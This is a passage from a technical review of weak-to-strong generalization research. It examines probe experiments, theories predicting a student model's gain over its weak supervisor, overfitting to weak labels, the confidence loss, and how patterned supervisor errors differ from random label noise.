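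The original weak-to-strong datasets have true labels, so researchers could test for expansion directly. They could paraphrase each question that the supervisor gets wrong, record how often the supervisor answers the paraphrase correctly, and check whether the student gives both versions the same answer.

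## Is the target concept linearly available in the student's representations?

The expansion theory describes the data and treats the student as a black box. Many other theories assume that the target concept is linearly available in the student's frozen representation. Researchers have tested this assumption by using linear probes and by comparing the representations of supervisors and students.

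### Two meanings of "linear"

In the simpler version of the assumption, the fixed features are the model's activations, usually those of its final layer. If h(x) is the list of activations for an input x, training only chooses the weights v in the prediction v·h(x). This describes a linear probe exactly, but not full fine-tuning, which also changes h.

Theorists extend the idea to full fine-tuning with an approximation. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. If Δ is small,

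f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·Δ

The prediction is again linear in fixed features, but each feature is now the gradient with respect to one of the model's weights. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024), by Wu and Sahai, uses the same linear setup for both cases.

A model with seven billion weights has seven billion gradient features but only a few thousand final activations. A concept can therefore be linear in the gradients without being linear in the activations, and a failed linear probe on the activations is evidence only against linearity in the activations. Linearity in the gradients is harder to test. With far more features than examples, some weighted sum of the features fits almost any set of training labels, so a good fit is little evidence that the concept is linear. A direct test would train a linear model on the gradient features with weak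 labels and compare its gain with that of a fully fine-tuned student.

### What a probe can establish

A probe that is trained on true labels and scores 90% on new examples shows that some weighted sum of the activations is about 90% accurate or better. If the probe scores only 60%, the concept may still be linear at another layer, or the probe may have had too little data. Even a perfect score would not establish the realizability that the misfit theorems need, because those theorems concern loss rather than accuracy.

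Discussions of probes often run together three claims that need different experiments.

| Claim | Experiment that would support it |
|---|---|
| The concept can be decoded from the activations | Train a probe on true labels |
| Weak labels are enough to find the concept | Train the same probe on weak labels and score it on true labels |
| The trained student uses the concept | Remove the concept from the student's activations and see whether its answers change |

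### Probes on the GPT-4 family

Burns and colleagues trained probes on the final activations of a strong model, using a subset of their language tasks. With true labels, the probes averaged 72% and full fine-tuning averaged 82%. They concluded that the final activations do not represent most of these tasks completely linearly. This is consistent with the failure of realizability in the GPT-2 tests of the misfit theorem.

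They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a probe on its new activations with true labels. The probe averaged 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. Training on the weak labels made the true concept easier to decode, even though those labels contained errors. Fine-tuning therefore improves the representation, which the simpler theories hold fixed.

Part of this improvement follows from how the model is built. The fine-tuned student's output layer is linear in its final activations, so a probe with enough data should do at least about as well as the student. Comparing the probe with the student is more informative, and the probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student. The student's activations evidently contained information about the right answers that its output layer did not fully use.

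The 78% is not itself a weak-to-strong result, because the probe needed true labels. Burns and colleagues suggest first training on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then looking for a probing method that works without true labels. Some of the six-point improvement may also have come from adapting to the kind of text in the task rather than from the weak labels, as the reward models adapted when they trained on conversations without preference labels. Fine-tuning on unrelated labels for the same texts would separate these effects.

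### Can weak labels find the concept?

A student can outperform its weak supervisor without changing its representations. Burns and colleagues froze both the supervisor and student language models and trained only probes on them. Accuracy was lower than with full fine-tuning but followed the same trends. In an image experiment, they trained a probe on a frozen vision model using labels from an older network with 56.6% accuracy. The probe reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on true labels.

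However, a decodable concept does not guarantee a gain over the supervisor. Another experiment, on science questions, trained supervisor and student probes on the same activations, but the supervisor used only the first k numbers of each activation vector. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor. The misfit theory predicts this result because such a student has almost no misfit.

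A student that is able to copy its supervisor can still outperform it, though. Wu and Sahai prove that, given enough weak labels, a linear student can learn the task even when it could represent its supervisor perfectly and the labels are barely better than guesses.

EleutherAI tried to use probes to improve on ordinary weak-to-strong training. It trained two kinds of probe on the weak labels, using activations from layer 16 of 32 in the pretrained Llama 3 8B. One was logistic regression, and the other predicted each example's label from the 50 examples with the most similar activations. EleutherAI hoped that a simple or heavily regularized probe would pick up whatever was prominent in the strong model's activations without learning the supervisor's particular errors.

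EleutherAI used the probes in three ways:

- It scored the probes' own predictions on the test set.
- It dropped the training examples on which a probe disagreed most with the weak label, usually 10% of the data, and trained the student on the rest.
- It replaced the weak labels with a probe's predictions and trained the student on those.

All three did worse overall than ordinary training, although the probes beat the student on a few datasets. Some probes had such low PGRs that EleutherAI cut them off the graph. Middle layers worked slightly better than early or late ones, but no choice of layer or regularization was clearly better than the original settings.

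EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks. The probe results are weak evidence for this because the probes were trained only on weak labels. They could have failed because the concept was not linearly represented at that layer, or because the weak labels trained them to predict something else. Training the same probes on true labels would distinguish these two explanations.

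### Probe accuracy during pretraining

Yao and colleagues compared probe accuracy with weak-to-strong accuracy across the pretraining checkpoints described earlier. The two rose together, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness task, and probe accuracy predicted weak-to-strong accuracy better than pretraining loss did. They interpret this as a sign that weak-to-strong gains depend on concepts becoming linearly decodable.

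The correlation is partly a result of the experiment's design. The students were linear layers on frozen models, so both quantities measure how well a linear classifier does on the same checkpoint, and they differ mainly in where the labels come from. The comparison also includes very early checkpoints, where classifiers do poorly with either source of labels. A harder test would use fully fine-tuned students and only checkpoints from after accuracy levelled off.

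### Predicting the student's error without labels

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman directly compare the supervisor's and student's representations. They reason that the supervisor makes errors where its representation cannot express the target, and that the student copies only the errors its own representation can express.

To formalize this, they take the student's n training inputs and compute a matrix K of inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs, keeping only the representation's largest components. They define

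P = (K/n)(K/n + βI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of regularization. Multiplying a list of labels by P preserves the patterns that the model expresses easily and shrinks the others. If y is the list of true labels, P_w belongs to the supervisor and P_s to the student, the theorem is

average squared difference between student and ceiling model ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

Here (I − P_w)y is what the supervisor misses, and P_s picks out the part of it that the student reproduces.

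The formula still contains the true labels. To remove them, Xue and colleagues use the norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the largest factor by which this product can stretch any list of labels. The norm therefore reflects the worst possible task instead of the actual one. With fixed settings, it would be the same for two tasks on the same texts, even if the supervisor were good at one and poor at the other.

They tested the measure in three setups, each with one student and many supervisors.

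| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Part trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small molecule models | Three molecular properties | Linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Linear layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, CosmosQA | Whole model |

In all three, the measure had a strong rank correlation with the student's final error. It also worked among the smaller language model supervisors, where activation size was a poor predictor. For the fully fine-tuned students, Xue and colleagues used activations from throughout the pretrained models because last-layer activations gave worse results.

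For these students, however, they tried up to 98 combinations of settings on each dataset and reported the best. Choosing the best combination requires knowing the students' errors, and therefore the true labels. The worst combinations still gave correlations of around 0.6, a more cautious estimate of how well the measure works without labels.

A simplified example from the same paper shows how differently the student's error and its gain can behave. The student's representation contains the true value exactly, and the supervisor's contains a noisy version in which a share η of the variance is signal. With many examples and a target variance of 1,

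supervisor's error = 1 − η

student's error = (1 − η)²

gain = η(1 − η)

Noise makes the supervisor underestimate the signal. The student filters out the noise but keeps the underestimate. When η is 0.6, the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16, a gain of 0.24. When η is 0.8, the errors fall to 0.20 and 0.04, and the gain falls to 0.16. The label-free measure falls steadily as η rises, so it ranks the students' errors perfectly. It would be a poor guide to the gain, which rises until η reaches 0.5 and then falls.

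### Does less overlap mean a larger gain?

Dong and colleagues propose another predictor in *Discrepancies are Virtue*. It depends on the intrinsic dimension of each model, which is roughly the number of independent directions in its features that matter for the task. Let d_w be this number for the supervisor, d_s the number for the student, and o the overlap, or the effective number of directions they share. With N weak labels and normally distributed features, their theorem implies

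student's variance / supervisor's variance = [o + (d_s/N)(d_w − o)] / d_w

The variance here comes from noise in the true labels that the supervisor trained on. In the shared directions, the effect of this noise carries over to the student in full. In the supervisor's other directions, its errors are effectively random for the student and average out as N grows. Suppose d_w is 200, d_s is 100 and N is 1,000. With an overlap o of 10, the student has 14.5% of the supervisor's variance, and with an overlap of 90 it has 50.5%. If the student has all of the supervisor's directions, o equals d_w and the variance does not fall, much as in the experiment with nested probes.

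The theory assumes that the target concept is linearly available in both models, meaning that a linear function of either model's features can approximate it with an error that is small compared with the label noise. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise in synthetic data, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 and Qwen, bias was much larger than variance, so this theory may explain only a small part of the gains there.

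The one language test used phrases from film reviews, with a 110-million-parameter ELECTRA model as the student and four smaller BERT models as the supervisors. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights and used the confidence loss for the students. They measured intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of trainable parameters that preserved 90% of the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy. The student's intrinsic dimension was 700. PGR tended to be higher when the overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's dimension, but they report no correlation coefficient.

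| Supervisor | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension | Reported overlap | Overlap / dimension | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 4.4 million | 7,000 | 81.1 | 1.2% | 111 |
| BERT-Mini | 11.2 million | 8,500 | 38.7 | 0.5% | 53 |
| BERT-Small | 28.8 million | 8,000 | 26.2 | 0.3% | 19 |
| BERT-Medium | 41.4 million | 4,000 | 8.5 | 0.2% | 7 |

The share falls steadily as the supervisor grows, so the result could just reflect the higher PGR that larger supervisors produce on language tasks. The shares are also so small that, according to the formula, the difference between 1.2% and 0.2% would by itself change the PGR by only about one percentage point.

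A more basic problem with the overlap estimates is that directions can be meaningfully compared only if both models use the same coordinates, and there is no natural way to match the weights of a BERT model with those of ELECTRA. Dong and colleagues sampled the same number D of gradient features from each model and compared the directions as if the coordinates matched. Two unrelated sets of directions would then overlap by about d_s × d_w / D, shown in the last column of the table, and the reported values are all within 35% of this chance overlap. Because D was 1% of the smaller model's parameter count, the chance overlap shrinks as the supervisor grows, regardless of what the models have learned.

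The same problem is even clearer in a test on photographs of faces, where a random rotation linked the two models' coordinates. For all five supervisors, the reported overlap is within 0.2% of a number calculated from the dimensions alone. The formula matched the synthetic experiments, in which Dong and colleagues set the overlap themselves, but the tests on real models do not show whether overlap matters. Xue and colleagues' measure avoids the problem because P_w and P_s both act on the same list of examples, so the models' coordinates don't need to match.

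### When the representation changes

In newer theories, training can change the student's features. Awano and Suzuki study a two-layer reward model whose pretrained features form separate groups for different tasks. They prove that the student can find the right direction for one task from a weak specialist's labels while keeping its features for other tasks. Standard supervised fine-tuning instead destroys features correlated with the target's. They confirmed this only on synthetic data, but researchers could test it in language models by fine-tuning one copy of a model on weak labels and another on true labels, then probing both for concepts unrelated to the task. The prediction would be wrong if the copy trained on weak labels lost as much about those concepts as the other copy.

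The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) starts from random weights and learns its features from the weak labels, so in principle a student can gain without a pretrained concept. The early Pythia and OLMo checkpoints did not gain, but their representations were frozen, so they could not learn new features on the task.

Plain fine-tuning can hide how much the pretrained representation contributed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares models pretrained from different random seeds. Even models with poor representations could fit the fine-tuning task. When training penalized changes to the representation, however, accuracy on familiar data ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and models with higher accuracy tended to generalize better (r = 0.67).

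That experiment did not involve weak labels, but the same penalty could show how much a weak-to-strong gain depends on changing the representation. If the gain remained under a strong penalty, the pretrained features would have been sufficient. Burns and colleagues tried two milder ways of protecting the features. In one, they trained a probe before fine-tuning the whole model, and in the other, they restricted the weight changes to a small number of directions. Neither improved on ordinary training in these preliminary, lightly tuned trials, so damage to the pretrained features was probably not what limited their students' performance.

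### Does the student use the concept?

A probe on the student's activations cannot show which information the student's answers depend on. After training on labels from the rule about "incredible" and "horrible", a model might represent a reviewer's complaints about the plot and still base its answer on those two words. The 78% probe illustrates that the activations can contain information that the output does not use.

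Testing whether the student uses the concept requires changing the student's activations. An experimenter could find the concept's direction with a probe, remove it from the activations, and score the student on the items where it had corrected its supervisor. If those corrections disappeared, and removing a random direction of the same size had little effect, the student probably relied on the concept to make them. The probe might still have found a direction that is only correlated with the one the student uses. Using models with a planted concept reduces this uncertainty, because the experimenter knows the right concept.

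## When does further training on weak labels start to hurt?

Limited fitting, the last of the four assumptions, implies that a student that represents the right concept can still end up copying its supervisor if it trains on the weak labels for too long. This assumption is the easiest of the four to test, because an experimenter only has to keep training and track accuracy on true labels.

### Two kinds of overfitting

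Overfitting usually means that a model trains on the same examples many times, memorises details peculiar to them, and gets worse on new ones. A student trained on weak labels can also overfit by learning the pattern in its supervisor's errors and repeating those errors on new items. Burns and colleagues point out that this can happen before the student has seen any example twice.

The two kinds can be told apart by how well the student fits the weak labels on new items.

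| What the student is learning | Fit to weak labels, training items | Fit to weak labels, new items | Accuracy on true labels, new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Improves | Improves | Rises |
| The supervisor's errors | Improves | Improves | Falls |
| Individual training examples | Improves | Worsens | Falls |

Early stopping on held-out weak labels ends training when the fit on new items stops improving. This guards against memorising but not against learning the supervisor's errors. The held-out labels contain the same kinds of error, so a student that learns these errors still appears to be improving.

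### The objection from perfect imitation

With unlimited weak labels and enough capacity, a student should learn to copy its supervisor exactly, so its PGR should be zero. A LessWrong post from November 2025 makes this argument in Bayesian terms. If the student's hypotheses include "the labels are whatever the supervisor would say", that hypothesis predicts the labels better than the truth does, and with enough data the student will favour it.

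One reply is that the student may have no such hypothesis. In the post's example, a weak model gives equal probability to a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Flips sampled one at a time from this model look like those of a fair coin, and a student that has only the two original hypotheses cannot represent a fair coin. A commenter objected that the weak model never predicts a mixed sequence. The example also fits weak-to-strong experiments poorly, because a trained supervisor is a fixed function that always gives the same input the same label.

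The post's comparison with game emulators is more convincing. Reproducing an old console exactly takes a computer much more powerful than the console itself. Copying every mistake a small model makes may likewise take far more capacity than doing the task well.

Another reply is based on inductive bias, the student's tendency to learn some functions before others. Pretraining may make the right answers easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. But the post concludes that a strong enough student with enough data will eventually learn the mistakes too. In practice, labels are limited and training stops at some point, and the student's gain over the supervisor may depend on both limits.

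Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by making imitation trivial. They stated the supervisor's answer in every prompt and asked the model what it thought. The average PGR with ordinary training was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Students evidently copy the supervisor when that is the easiest way to fit the labels. The experiment does not show how many labels would produce the same result with normal prompts.

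The LessWrong post proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels, so that each additional label counts for less and all of them together provide a finite amount of evidence. Giving every label the same reduced weight would not be enough, because the total would still grow without limit as labels were added. The post reports no experiment with this method.

### Rise and fall within one epoch

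Burns and colleagues trained their reward models for a single epoch, or one pass through the training data, and tracked their accuracy on true labels during training. Accuracy typically rose throughout when supervisor and student were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the epoch. The student saw each comparison only once, so repeated exposure to the same examples cannot explain the fall.

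Burns and colleagues measured the harm from further training by comparing the student at various stopping points with the same student at the point where it performed best on the true test labels. This comparison gives an estimate of how much ideal stopping would improve performance.

| Task and method | Compared with | Advantage of the best stopping point, in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, ordinary training | End of training | About 5 points |
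| Language tasks, ordinary training | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks, ordinary training | Stopping by weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks with large gaps, ordinary training | Stopping by weak labels | 15 points |
| Language tasks with large gaps, confidence loss | Stopping by weak labels | About 5 points |

On the language tasks, using weak labels to decide when to stop training recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. One would expect this if most of the damage came from learning the supervisor's errors and a smaller part from memorising during the second epoch. This split is approximate because the figures are medians over many model pairs and tasks.

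The measured accuracy at the best stopping point is also biased upward, because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally accurate and each measurement has an independent error of about one percentage point. The highest measurement will be about 1.5 points too high on average, which is 15 points of PGR if the supervisor and ceiling are 10 points apart. Burns and colleagues scored all checkpoints on the same test items, so the errors were not independent, and they describe the overstatement as slight. Choosing the stopping point on one set of true labels and scoring the student on another would remove this bias.

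When the gap between the weak supervisor and the student was large, accuracy did not keep rising as the student fitted the weak labels better. These curves therefore support limiting how closely the student fits those labels. With small gaps, accuracy usually kept rising through the single epoch of training, so the curves don't show whether further training would eventually hurt those students.

Students overfit most when the gap between student and supervisor was large, even though larger students repeat fewer of their supervisors' errors. These findings are compatible because a student much stronger than its supervisor has more correct answers to lose, and it can lose some of them and still repeat fewer errors than a smaller student does.

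### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues designed the confidence loss to let the student disagree with its supervisor. Ordinary training pulls the student's probability for a class towards the weak label w. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture instead:

target = (1 − α)w + αs

Here s is 1 if the student currently favours the class and 0 otherwise. The cut-off is set so that exactly half of each batch gets a 1, which uses the fact that the classes are balanced. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

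Suppose the supervisor gives a class a probability of 0.1 and the student gives it 0.6. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.775, so training makes the student more confident in its disagreement. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.55, so the student becomes less confident but keeps its answer. If the cut-off is close to one half and α is at least 0.5, the weak label for an item can't overturn the student's answer to it, although training on other items still can.

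The weak labels therefore influence the student most early in training, while α is small. After that, the student trains largely on its own answers. This resembles a gradual form of early stopping, but it can also entrench the student's early mistakes.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced overfitting, as the last two rows of the table show. But preventing late overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole improvement of about 55 points, because ideal stopping added only 15 points to ordinary training at large gaps. Students trained with the confidence loss probably reached an accuracy that ordinary training never reached.

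Burns and colleagues tried other ways of discouraging imitation, but none clearly improved on ordinary training. They tried stronger weight decay, which keeps the model's weights small, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, as well as averaging the weights over training and penalizing the student for answering paraphrases differently. When they added random noise to the weak labels, students imitated their supervisors less, especially early in training, but did not become more accurate. These trials were preliminary and involved little tuning, but the result with added noise suggests that reducing imitation is not enough by itself, since a student can stop copying the supervisor's correct answers along with its errors.

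The confidence loss also has limits. It was slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. On some datasets it helped little or did harm, for instance when the student and supervisor were close in size. The balancing step is practical only for tasks with few classes. When the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, the average PGR with the confidence loss was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

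*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes a retest on open models, with Qwen-14B as the student.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, ordinary training | Student, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
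| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases and made almost no difference in a fifth. With GPT-2 as the supervisor on BoolQ, it left the student 2.7 points below the supervisor, although the ceiling was 25 points above the supervisor. A wide gap between supervisor and ceiling is therefore not enough for the method to work. Ordinary training had gained only one point in this case, so the student may have had few correct answers of its own for the loss to reinforce. The paper reports only final scores, so it is unclear whether the loss reduced overfitting here.

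### How far can a close imitator drift from its supervisor?

Yao and colleagues approach the same problem with a theorem in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It is the square-root bound from the discussion of misfit:

|student's loss − supervisor's loss| ≤ C × √misfit

The researchers conclude that training works against itself, because it minimizes the very quantity that leaves room for a gain.

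The theorem as stated does not specify C, and with an unspecified constant no single measurement can contradict it. The proof in the appendix does supply a value,

C = (√2/γ) × log(1/γ)

where γ is the smallest probability that the models ever give to any class. If γ is 0.01, C is about 650. A misfit of 0.01 then allows the losses to differ by 65, but no loss can exceed log(100), or 4.6, when every probability is at least 0.01. The bound rules something out only if the misfit is below γ²/2, which is 0.00005 here.

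A shorter argument gives a smaller constant. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about KL divergence, implies that the two models' probabilities differ by at most √(misfit/2) on average. If no probability is below γ, a change of δ in a probability changes its logarithm by at most δ/γ. The losses therefore differ by at most √(misfit/2)/γ. For γ = 0.01, the constant multiplying √misfit is about 71, and the bound becomes informative when misfit falls below about 0.004.

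Even with a small constant, the bound would not predict when further training starts to hurt. It holds for any two models with probabilities above γ, whether or not one learned from the other. As the misfit shrinks, the bound restricts the student's loss to a narrower range around the supervisor's, but the student's loss can still rise or fall within that range.

### Longer training on harmlessness preferences

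Yao and colleagues trained their GPT-2 and Pythia students for one epoch in their main experiments, but also tried training them for more. Each student trained on 4,000 weakly labelled pairs of responses, and the smallest model in each family supervised three larger ones.

Accuracy fell with further training, as limited fitting predicts. GPT-2-XL, the largest student in its family, ended up less accurate than its supervisor, which scored 90.95%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the student's capacity to overfit to the weak labels.

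Imitation alone does not easily explain that result, because a student that learned to match its supervisor on new items would approach 90.95%, not fall clearly below it. Memorising could take it lower, and is plausible after several passes through only 4,000 pairs. Yao and colleagues describe the extra epochs as a way to reduce the misfit, but they do not report the misfit or the disagreement on test items. Those measurements would have shown which kind of overfitting occurred.

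They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident on a group of items and right on 70% of them, its calibration error on that group is 0.10. The expected calibration error averages these differences over all items. It was 0.042 for the GPT-2 supervisor and 0.049 for the Pythia supervisor, and larger models tended to have higher errors. Longer training lowered both the students' calibration errors and their accuracy. Both changes moved the students closer to their supervisors, which is some evidence of imitation.

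A second theorem in the same paper concerns calibration and has no free constant. For two classes, it states that the calibration errors of student and supervisor differ by at most

√(1 − exp(−misfit))

This makes the bound much easier to test than the first theorem, and a small example contradicts it. Suppose half of all items are positive and the supervisor gives every item a probability of 0.5 of being positive, so it is perfectly calibrated. A student gives every positive item 0.49 and every negative item 0.51. The misfit is 0.0002, so the calibration error should be at most 0.014. But all of the items at 0.49 are positive and none of the items at 0.51 are, so the error is 0.51. The convergence that Yao and colleagues observed is therefore a finding about their models, since a small misfit does not guarantee it in general.

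### Can a student fit every weak label and still improve?

Some theories predict that fitting the weak labels perfectly can be harmless, which statisticians call benign overfitting. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai study a linear student that has more features than weak labels and fits every label exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. The supervisor's features are a subset of the student's.

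The student improves because its features emphasize the true direction more strongly than the supervisor's do. Each weak label contains a little information about that direction, and these contributions add up. The errors spread over a very large number of other directions, where each has little effect on new items. If S is the strength of the true signal in the student's prediction and N that of everything else, then

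accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(S/N)/π

The student scores 75% when the two are equal and about 90% when the signal is three times as strong.

Wu and Sahai prove that, as the problem grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if the number of weak labels is above a threshold and 50% if it is below. They expect the student to start imitating the weak labels once these far outnumber the features, but do not prove this. Their simulations used 50 true labels and no language model.

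Related theories make similar predictions. In the simplified example from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student improves on its supervisor even though it fits its training labels almost perfectly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that overfitting can be benign or harmful in a network that learns its own features, depending on the size of

np²ν⁴ / (σ⁴d)

Here n is the number of weak labels, p the share of examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern, ν the strength of the hard pattern, σ the noise and d the input dimension. Overfitting is benign when this quantity is large enough, so if the share of examples with both patterns is halved, the student needs four times as many labels.

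Fine-tuned language models appear to meet one condition of Wu and Sahai's theory, because they have billions of gradient features and only thousands of labels. But the theory describes students that fit every weak label exactly, and Burns and colleagues stopped training long before their students did. Yao and colleagues trained for longer, and accuracy fell. This does not contradict the theory, because they did not report whether the students fitted all their training labels, and the theory predicts harm when there are too few labels.

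The closest match is Burns and colleagues' experiment with nested probes, where the supervisor's features were a subset of the student's, as Wu and Sahai assume. The student barely improved when trained on 13,000 weak labels, which probably outnumbered its activations. This is consistent with Wu and Sahai's expectation that the student imitates its supervisor when labels outnumber features. Repeating the experiment with fewer labels than activations, and training the probe until it fits every label, would show whether some range of label counts produces real gains.

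### What early-stopping theories predict

In the theory of Medvedev and colleagues, by contrast, the gain depends on stopping before the student has fitted the weak labels completely. An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose the prediction has two independent parts. The truth is 1 in the first part and 0 in the second, and the supervisor predicts 1 and 0.5. Its squared error is 0.25. The student starts at zero and learns the first part ten times as fast as the second, so that after time t

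true loss = exp(−2t) + 0.25 × (1 − exp(−t/10))²

| Training time | Student's true loss | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The misfit falls throughout training, but the true loss reaches a minimum and then rises back to the supervisor's loss. If the student learned the supervisor's error faster than the truth, stopping early would not help. This explanation therefore depends on how quickly students learn different kinds of error.

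Medvedev and colleagues prove that a gain can arise in networks with random, untrained features just because the student is larger. They also prove limits on how large the gain can be. Oliveira and Paquette find that the student's error can be as small as the order of the teacher's error squared, but that the improvement can be smaller or absent, depending on the target and when training stops.

Burns and colleagues observed a rise and fall with the shape that early-stopping theories predict. But they used pretrained students and measured accuracy instead of loss. They also stopped training while the students were still far from copying their supervisors, so they did not observe the predicted end point. The theories do not predict GPT-2-XL's drop below its supervisor, because a student that only fits the weak labels more and more closely should end up level with its supervisor.

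The earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, which did not gain, were closer to the theory's setting because their features were almost random. But their supervisors were pretrained language models, whereas the theory assumes the teacher is a smaller network with random features. A fairer test would use untrained models of two sizes and record the student's loss and misfit at many points during training. The theory would predict a temporary gain followed by a return to the supervisor's loss.

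## Does random label noise stand in for real weak-model errors?

A student can overfit to its supervisor only if the supervisor's errors follow a pattern. Many experiments on imperfect labels flip a random share of correct labels, which produces errors with no pattern. This makes the error rate easy to control, but students overcome random flips much more easily than most real errors.

### The same error rate with and without a pattern

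Suppose a dataset contains ten types of item, with 101 similar items of each type. In one version, the experimenter flips 30% of the labels at random. In the other, a supervisor labels seven types correctly and mislabels every item of the other three. Both sets of labels are 70% accurate.

Suppose the student gives every item of a type that type's most common label. With random flips, the wrong label is in the majority for fewer than one type in 50,000, so the student is almost always 100% accurate. With the patterned supervisor, the student copies all three of the supervisor's mistakes and scores 70%. Averaging out random flips requires enough similar items, however. With only five items per type, the wrong label would be in the majority 16% of the time.

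Random flips also change what training rewards. If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the input, a student with error rate r on new items disagrees with their labels at the rate

disagreement = e + (1 − 2e)r

With random label noise at e = 0.3, a perfect student disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a student with a 10% error rate disagrees with 34%. The student that best fits new labels is therefore the most accurate one. With the patterned supervisor, a perfect student also disagrees with 30% of the labels, but a student that copies the supervisor exactly disagrees with none.

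### Why standard noise models do not describe a supervisor

This difference is why Lang and colleagues object to treating weak supervision as ordinary label noise. In class-conditional noise, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A positive review containing "horrible" would be no more likely to be mislabeled than any other positive review, but the word rule always mislabels it.

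Tsybakov noise lets the chance of error vary with the input but limits how often the label can be close to a coin flip. Instance-dependent noise is more flexible and gives each input its own probability of error. A fixed supervisor fits this model only if every probability is 0 or 1. Lang and colleagues argue that the model then no longer describes noise usefully, because relabelling the same input would always repeat the same mistake.

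A fixed error can act like random noise for a student whose representation leaves out the detail the error depends on, because the student cannot learn when the error will occur. For linear students and squared loss, Li and Cai show that the student's error can be anywhere from A to A + E, where A is the ceiling error and E is the supervisor's error, depending on how much of the supervisor's error the student can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

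### Flipping labels to match a weak model's accuracy

Burns and colleagues tested the two extremes with linear probes on science questions. At one extreme, they used the nested probes described earlier, so the student could copy its supervisor exactly. The student agreed with the supervisor on test items much more often than the supervisor was correct, so it had learned many of the supervisor's errors. At the other extreme, they trained the student on true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. This student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

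They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the model's features. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, removing the added errors but keeping the supervisor's own. This may explain why adding random noise to weak labels in their main experiments reduced imitation without improving accuracy.

For the language tasks, they compared a weak model's labels with five artificial sets that had the same error rate.

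| Labels that are wrong | What a student could learn from the errors |
|---|---|
| Those the weak model got wrong | The weak model's own pattern of mistakes |
| A random selection | Nothing that carries over to new items |
| Those of the longest texts | A rule based on length |
| Those of the shortest texts | A rule based on length |
| Those the ceiling model was least confident about | To answer wrongly on items that are hard for the strong model |
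| Those the ceiling model got right most confidently | To answer wrongly on items that are easy for the strong model |

Students' results varied widely even though all the sets of labels were equally accurate. Students began to copy errors much sooner when the errors were on the longest texts than when they came from a weak model. When labels were flipped at random, students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Results with a weak model's errors fell between these two cases, and students often improved early and then overfit.

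Burns and colleagues conclude that students generalize better when errors are harder to imitate. The probe experiment is the cleaner evidence because it compares equally accurate labels that the student can either reproduce perfectly or not predict at all. The artificial language errors also differ in which items they affect, and a wrong label on an easy item may do more damage than one on a hard item even if both are equally predictable.

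### Spurious correlations

A spurious feature, such as text length, predicts the label in some data but has nothing to do with the right answer. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* studies supervisors that learn such features because one group is rare in their training data. In bird photographs, for instance, most waterbirds appear against water, so a supervisor may rely on the background. The rare group is birds against an unusual background, such as waterbirds on land.

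The paper analyses linear students with many weak labels. If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, the gain in squared loss is proportional to

m + M[(t − a)² − (b − a)²]

Here a, b and t are the minority's shares of the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data. m is the number of group-related directions in the supervisor's features, and M measures how far apart the groups are in those features.

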